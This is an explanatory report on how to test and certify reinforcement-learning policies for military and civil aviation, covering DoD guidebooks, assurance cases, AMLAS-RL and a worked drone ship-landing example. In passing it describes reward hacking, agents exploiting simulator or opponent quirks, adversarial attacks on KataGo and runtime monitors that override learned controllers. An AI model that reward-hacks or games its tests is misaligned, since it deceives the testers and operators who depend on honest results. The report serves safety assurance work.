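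A learned policy that lands a drone safely in winds of 0, 10, 20 and 30 knots might still crash between 13 and 15, so testers cannot conclude, as they normally would, that it can land in any wind up to 30 knots. The guidebook therefore recommends a separate search for the worst case, in which each result determines the next test. A slightly rough landing at 10 knots might lead the search to try 11 and 12 next, but if nothing unusual happened at 10, it could still miss the problem. The available search tools are also designed for use with an approved simulator, so they will not find failures caused by something the simulator leaves out.

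The second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), appeared in September. It covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control. It excludes decision aids, such as a program that only advises a commander.

**Test coverage.** The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, enemies and teammates. Twenty factors with three possible values each have 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A single computer running one simulated test per second would need 110 years to try them all.

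Testers can reduce the number of tests with combinatorial testing, which the operational test manual mentions. Thirty well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of values. This works well if failures depend on one or two factors, such as fog and a wet runway. But any four factors have 81 combinations, so thirty tests must miss at least 51 of them. The February guidebook warns that such methods may not capture everything a learned model can do.

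More simulation would help, provided testers vary the conditions. The autonomy guidebook notes that repeating a test under one set of conditions measures how much the system's behavior varies under those conditions but reveals little about others. It recommends combining several methods, including formal verification, searches for unusual results, and runtime assurance, in which a separate safety system can override a learned controller.

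Engineers can read the code that trains a network but often cannot work out what the network has learned, which makes it a black box. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but stops for a certain shade of red. It would pass any test in which only stop signs had that colour.

For combat systems, the problem is worse because developers have little representative data on foreign forces. A fighter agent could likewise learn to exploit a habit of its simulated opponents and perform well until it meets a pilot without that habit. The guidebook's remedies include adversarial testing, continued testing after the military accepts the system, and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Each can reduce the chance that a mistake goes unnoticed, though none makes the network readable.

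Some systems use dynamic learning, meaning they continue to learn after deployment. A vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches might learn to avoid all brown surfaces, including roads it needs. It might also forget how to handle rare but important situations as it adapts to common ones. A test shows only how such a system behaves at the time, and its behaviour may have changed a week later.

The guidebook does not treat this as a reason to forbid dynamic learning. An enemy can study and exploit a system that never changes, as the attackers did with frozen copies of KataGo, and a system that adapts might prevent this. Testers would have to show that adapting is worth losing a stable test result.

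A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily keep learning during use. If it is frozen, its test results remain relevant as long as the conditions and the rest of the system stay the same. The operational test manual excludes such a policy, yet it requires testers to study unexpected behaviour in other systems that learn and change during use. A frozen policy could be easier to test than those systems.

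### Civil aviation has made a similar choice

The AI rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, but defer reinforcement learning. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe), which also starts with supervised learning. By June 2027, they aim to finish analysing what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, and rules based on that analysis would take longer.

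Leaving reinforcement learning out of test rules has different effects in civil and military aviation. A civil aircraft needs a regulator's approval before it enters service. Without an accepted way to show that a learned policy is safe, the manufacturer has to persuade the regulator to accept a method for that particular aircraft, which will usually delay deployment. The US military approves its own systems, so a gap in its manual could make deployment easier, because the manual then lacks detailed requirements but doesn't prohibit anything.

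The boundary between training methods is not always clear in aviation. Engineers used supervised learning to train the small networks in the experimental version of ACAS Xu to reproduce an existing table of advice. If they had trained the same networks by trial and error in a simulator, that would have been reinforcement learning, but the finished software might have given almost identical advice.

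A developer could train a policy by reinforcement learning, record its choices and train a second network to copy them. The second network would have learned from labelled examples, but it would probably fail in the same situations as the first. Regulators who looked only at the last stage of training could approve it under rules not meant for it. They would avoid this if the amount of evidence they required depended on what the software controls and how it could fail, as well as on how it learned.

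### Speed, savings and the people who do the testing

The Pentagon has been trying to adopt AI faster while the test rules remain incomplete. Its January 2026 AI strategy set up seven priority projects. One, Swarm Forge, is meant to discover new ways of fighting with AI and expand them through competition. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles. Both involve sequences of decisions against an enemy, a kind of problem for which developers often consider reinforcement learning.

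The June memorandum gives the main argument for faster deployment. The White House says earlier governments created "undue bureaucracy" that kept useful technology from soldiers, while rival states continued to deploy autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. Delaying deployment for a long test programme can also lead to deaths if an opponent's aircraft react faster.

Testers accept part of this argument. The autonomy guidebook lists both delays from outdated or excessive testing and the fielding of an unreliable system among the risks to a military programme. The memorandum still requires testing and calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It also bars suppliers from materially modifying an AI system that the armed forces rely on unless the government knows and approves. This could make test results more dependable, because the version in use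 is less likely to differ from the version that passed.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and give up its contractors. He described some of its work as redundant, and the Pentagon expected to save about $300 million a year. Removing duplicated work could speed up testing without weakening it, but the argument for savings is hard to reconcile with the department's own advice, which increases the amount of work. The February guidebook calls for testers to take part throughout an AI system's development, and the operational test manual adds new tests whenever a model or its environment changes significantly. The office is also responsible for the manual that still needs procedures for reinforcement learning.

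Critics have focused on the loss of legal and political safeguards. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth what the department was considering as it revised its policies, and warned that "bad things could happen" if it moved without enough thought.

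NOTUS also described a bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, making them harder for a defence secretary to change. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but a panel's approval does not make a bill law. Putting the current directive into law would not close the technical gap either, because the directive requires adequate tests without specifying how to test a learned policy.

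A defence official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions and that the operator is responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. The directive sets a less strict standard, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can allow a weapon to complete an attack without a person approving each step.

Testers also have to evaluate human supervision. An operator may be able to reject a bad plan after studying it for an hour but have no time to correct an aircraft that makes 50 decisions a second. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its autonomy guidebook that its measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature.

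## What a deployment standard would have to require

Testers have no agreed procedure for judging a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but they can organise whatever evidence they collect into an assurance case, a type of structured argument that is well established in safety engineering. Railways, nuclear plants and makers of medical devices already use assurance cases, which they usually call "safety cases".

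### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, as defined in the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means the makers have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The argument then deals with each hazard in turn: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

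In this example, the engineers look for flaws in their own argument as they build it. They find that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, a hazard missing from their list, and add a claim to cover it. They also realise that patients may not follow the guide. Evidence of whether patients follow it, such as audits, will exist only once the pump is in use, so the case is still incomplete at approval.

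A challenge can rebut a claim by giving evidence that the claim is false, or undercut it by showing that its supposed evidence does not support it. A crash in light wind would rebut the claim that the lunar lander can land in light wind. Discovering that the simulator had no wind would undercut that claim, although the claim could still be true.

### How an assurance case can mislead

In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturers had taken four years to write its safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts the official inquiry's finding that the safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper remedy, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The inquiry also found that the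 people who operated the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave calls such documents "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers set out to show that a system is safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. The supplier of a learned policy can introduce the bias in many ways, such as by choosing the baseline or the test scenarios after seeing some results.

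Engineers can reduce the bias by making the search for objections part of the job. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a documented search for "defeaters", doubts that would invalidate the argument. It also describes writing a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that anyone who dismisses a doubt should record the reason so reviewers can check it. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short and giving operators a major role in writing them.

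Some researchers calculate a numerical confidence in the main claim of an assurance argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of the proposed techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. A standard would therefore do better to set pass marks for things that testers can count, such as crashes.

### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

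*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building an assurance case while engineers develop a learned component. The method is designed mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

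| Stage | Original method | Changes for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | They translate these into measurable terms, such as how tightly a box must fit around a pedestrian in an image | Requirements cover sequences of actions, and engineers flag any that conflict with the agent's main goal |
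| 3. Data | They collect separate data for training, internal tests and verification | A plan for each activity replaces the data sets, and an independent team keeps the verification plan from the developers |
| 4. Learning | Developers build and test the model and record their design choices | The record includes the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Testers check the model against the requirements | Testers follow the hidden plan and look for reward hacking |
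| 6. Deployment | Engineers test the model inside the complete system and log its errors | The log covers the sequence of events before each error |

The original method judges data by four properties, and Imrie and colleagues apply them to simulators. A simulator must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply inputs like those from the real sensors (relevance). The training plan must also make the agent explore widely and revisit situations where necessary (balance). Developers can use the reward to tell whether the agent is learning, but Imrie and colleagues advise them to assume it reveals very little about the agent's overall behaviour.

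They tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones:

| | Missions | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | | At least 60% | At most 20 steps | At most 10% |
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verification from random positions | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
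| Verification from positions near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the team should return to Stage 3 and reconsider its plans. Without the hidden, targeted test, the vehicle would have gone on to deployment.

The pass marks in this example are too loose for a real approval. With 500 missions, the 95% interval around the observed success rate of 60.8% runs from 56.5% to 65.1%, so the true rate could easily be below the required 60%. The written requirement also limits time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the team compared that limit with an average, which can be within the limit even when many missions exceed it.

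A mathematical check on a simplified model of the vehicle gave results similar to those of the random tests. However, the published formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so, taken literally, they require a crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended meaning, but reviewers of a real assurance case would need to catch such an error.

The vehicle also existed only in a simulator, which Imrie and colleagues assumed to be perfect for this example. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, which would test how well the method handles the sim-to-real gap.

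### Eleven elements of a standard

AMLAS-RL organises the work but leaves each project to choose its own targets. A deployment standard would also need pass conditions. The table lists eleven proposed elements and shows how each would apply to a hypothetical drone that lands itself on a ship. All the numbers in the example are invented.

| Element | Pass condition | Ship-landing example |
|---|---|---|
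| Operating envelope | Operators can check every limit before each use, and the system refuses to start outside them | Wind up to 25 knots, deck roll up to 5°, visibility of at least 1 km |
| Failure-rate target | Someone other than the supplier sets it before testing, according to the harm a failure could do | Fewer than 1 serious failure per 1,000 landings |
| Frozen, identified policy | The same digital fingerprint appears in every test record and on the system in use | One version of the network on one type of flight computer |
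| Conventional baseline | The policy fails less often than the present system, which its own engineers have tuned | The drone's current autopilot |
| Validated simulator | It predicts real results that its developers have not seen, within limits set beforehand | Touchdown point correct to within 20 cm in at least 95 of 100 landings |
| Withheld scenarios | The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below the target | At most 12 serious failures in 20,000 simulated landings |
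| Independent opponent | A separate team with a stated computing budget finds no failure that the present system would avoid | 30% of the computation used to train the policy |
| Fallback | It recovers from deliberately bad commands throughout the envelope | The drone climbs away and the current autopilot takes over |
| Limited live trials | No serious failure occurs in a number of trials set beforehand | 300 landings for restricted use, 3,000 for full use |
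| Retesting | Any change suspends approval until testers establish which evidence still applies | A retrained network repeats every test |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | A named person outside the project can stop all use, and a drill has shown that the order works | One serious failure grounds every drone |

Some of these elements have official support. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice for British military aviation, recommends learned models that stay fixed within a defined operating domain. It also recommends safety monitors built with traditional techniques. Where AI replaces an existing system, the notice suggests that at least matching the old system's performance may be an appropriate target.

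### The ship-landing example step by step

Suppose the current autopilot has about two serious failures per 1,000 landings, and the navy wants to halve that rate. The navy counts a landing as a serious failure if the aircraft hits anything other than the landing area, falls into the sea or lands hard enough to need repairs.

Testers compare the simulator's predicted touchdown points with those from 100 landings by the current autopilot that the developers have not seen. Only 88 predictions are correct, because the simulator leaves out the turbulent air behind the ship's hangar. Engineers add the turbulence, and the simulator predicts 97 of 100 new landings correctly. Testers will have to repeat this check with the new policy's own landings, since the policy may approach the deck in ways the autopilot never does.

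**Opponent.** The independent team trains an adversarial policy that controls the gusts and the deck's motion within the envelope. The budget of 30% is slightly more than most attacks on the hardened versions of KataGo needed. The opponent finds a sequence of gusts that pushes the drone off the deck, although the current autopilot can handle the same gusts. The developers retrain the policy, which gives it a new fingerprint. Testers then prepare new withheld scenarios, and the team trains a new opponent from scratch. That opponent finds no such failure.

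In 20,000 simulated landings using withheld scenarios, the retrained policy has 12 serious failures, while the current autopilot has 44 in the same scenarios. The retrained policy's estimated failure rate is 0.6 per 1,000 landings, with a 95% upper bound of 0.97. One more failure would have put the bound above the target. The bound does not account for simulator errors, so the navy still needs live trials.

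The fallback is a runtime assurance system that watches each approach and can order the drone to climb away. Testers give the drone deliberately bad commands in 60 real approaches, and the fallback recovers every time. By the rule of three, it could still fail in up to 5% of such cases. If the policy needed rescuing in 1% of landings, the combined failure rate would be at most 1 in 2,000, provided the two failures were independent. But a gust that throws off the policy may also defeat the fallback, so the navy counts failures of the complete system.

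**Live trials.** A safety pilot supervises 300 landings on a deck with no people on it. A recovery by the fallback does not count as a serious failure, but one by the safety pilot does, because no safety pilot will be there in normal use. After 300 landings without a serious failure, the upper bound on the serious failure rate is 1%, ten times the target. The navy then permits restricted use with an empty deck and counts further landings towards the 3,000 it needs for full approval. At least 1,000 must take place near the limits for wind and roll, or almost all the landings could be easy ones. Even then, the upper bound for those rough conditions alone would still be as high as 3 per 1,000.

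**Stopping rule.** The trial ends at the first serious failure, and the policy does not pass. If the policy completes 3,000 landings without one, it is approved. The navy must not relax this rule after seeing the results. Suppose it responded to a single serious failure in the first 3,000 landings by extending the trial to 4,750, the length normally required when one failure is allowed. A policy with a true serious-failure rate of 1 in 1,000 landings would then have a 7.6% chance of approval instead of 5%.

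Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If the supplier submits ten versions that each fail once in 1,000 landings, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Allowing two attempts while keeping the overall chance of such a pass at 5% would take about 3,700 landings without a failure per attempt.

**Monitoring.** After full approval, an officer outside the project reviews every serious failure and can withdraw the drone from all ships. After each such failure, the drones stay grounded until investigators know whether the cause lies inside the envelope. One failure does not prove that the policy misses its target, since even a rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce one or two failures in 3,000 landings. The officer also tracks how often the fallback takes over, because a rise could reveal a problem before an accident.

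### Cost and delay

At 20 landings a day, the full trial would take 150 days. The paperwork also takes time. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the original method. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge that many people question whether safety cases are worth their substantial cost.

The trial would protect the navy from bad policies, but it would also reject many good ones, and a supplier could fairly object to that. A policy that fails once in 2,000 landings, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. Even a policy that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate would fail the trial about a quarter of the time. A longer trial that allows a few failures would reject fewer good policies, but it would cost more.

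Staged approval shortens the navy's wait for the drone. The navy can start using it after 15 days of live landings, in conditions where a crash would destroy only the drone, and gather the rest of the evidence through routine use. The amount of testing can also depend on the possible harm. The Military Aviation Authority already adjusts its scrutiny of uncrewed aircraft to the risk they pose to life.

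Some safety work requires few resources compared with thousands of flights. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes a team that analysed the possible interactions between people, software and an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required safety processes, but before it flew, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

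Staged approval works less well where even the first stage could do great harm. A navy can clear the deck to keep people safe during early trials, but no similar precaution would protect airline passengers in a crash. An easy stage may also provide little evidence of how a system will perform in a harder one. Commanders who have come to rely on a drone in calm weather may want to use it in a storm before anyone has tested it in one.

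### Tasks without a clear operating envelope

A navy can state the limits for a landing, but nobody can list every situation that a system for planning military operations might face. The Department of Defense suggests task-based certification, in which testers approve a system for one task at a time, much as human trainees earn qualifications in stages. An uncrewed aircraft might qualify to take off and land before it qualifies to patrol or refuel. Testers can break each task into smaller parts, set measures of success and withhold approval when the evidence for a task is too weak.

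This makes the problem more manageable but does not remove it. A system with 20 approved tasks has 190 possible pairs of tasks and 1,140 possible groups of three, and a task that is safe alone may be dangerous in combination with another. The system can also choose the wrong task to do next. Human qualifications also assume that someone who has mastered a set of tasks will show reasonable judgment in situations those tasks don't cover. KataGo has lost to attacks that amateurs can defeat, which suggests that this assumption is weaker for a learned policy.

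Another approach is to limit the system's actions instead of the situations it may meet. A company might let a network defender isolate office computers but require a person's approval before it acts on a server. Permitted actions can still do harm in combination, as they did when the simulated defender restored a machine at every step without breaking any rule.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers very capable general-purpose AI. One of its examples is the claim that monitoring will detect every new kind of cyber attack within a day. If engineers cannot remove a doubt about such a claim, they may record it as a "residual doubt", but they still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable because the method sets no threshold. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose extensions to conventional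 safety methods, but they expect these only to partly close the gap with conventional systems.

The Department of Defense also recommends that testing continue after a system enters service. For open-ended tasks, this may be the only way to find some problems, but relying on it is acceptable only if people will notice a failure and can recover from it. Otherwise, the standard should require reviewers to refuse approval for the open-ended task and consider narrower uses.

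### Updates that outpace testing

If the supplier updated the landing policy every month, it would produce about five newer versions during one 150-day trial. If every version needed a full trial, the navy's approved policy would always be out of date.

Engineers can avoid some retesting through code isolation, which separates safety-critical software from the rest. A change to the drone's camera storage would then need only a short test, if they can show that it does not affect the landing system. They can also run automated simulations on every new version overnight and reject any that fail before paying for test flights.

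Code isolation does not help much with the policy itself, because one network produces all its behaviours. Retraining the policy to handle one kind of gust could change how it lands in still air, just as hardening KataGo weakened its ordinary play, so the retrained network needs new validation evidence.

Testers could fit a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and predict the next one's performance. The Department of Defense describes such growth curves as a way to estimate when a system will be good enough, but warns that most models do not account for changes in the environment. The curves may help a navy decide when to start a trial, but they should not replace it.

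The simplest solution is to keep the approved version in service while testers examine its successor. This works well if the new version only saves fuel or lands faster. But suppose an enemy learns to imitate the ship's landing signal and lure the drone into the sea. The operator must then choose between an approved version with a known weakness and a corrected version with no record of live landings.

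While testers check the correction, a navy could return to its old autopilot if it has maintained that system and kept its crews in practice, and if the old autopilot does not rely on the same signal. A fighter agent in the middle of a war may have no adequate substitute. A commander might then reasonably use the corrected version before the tests are complete, but should record the reason and set an expiry date for the permission.
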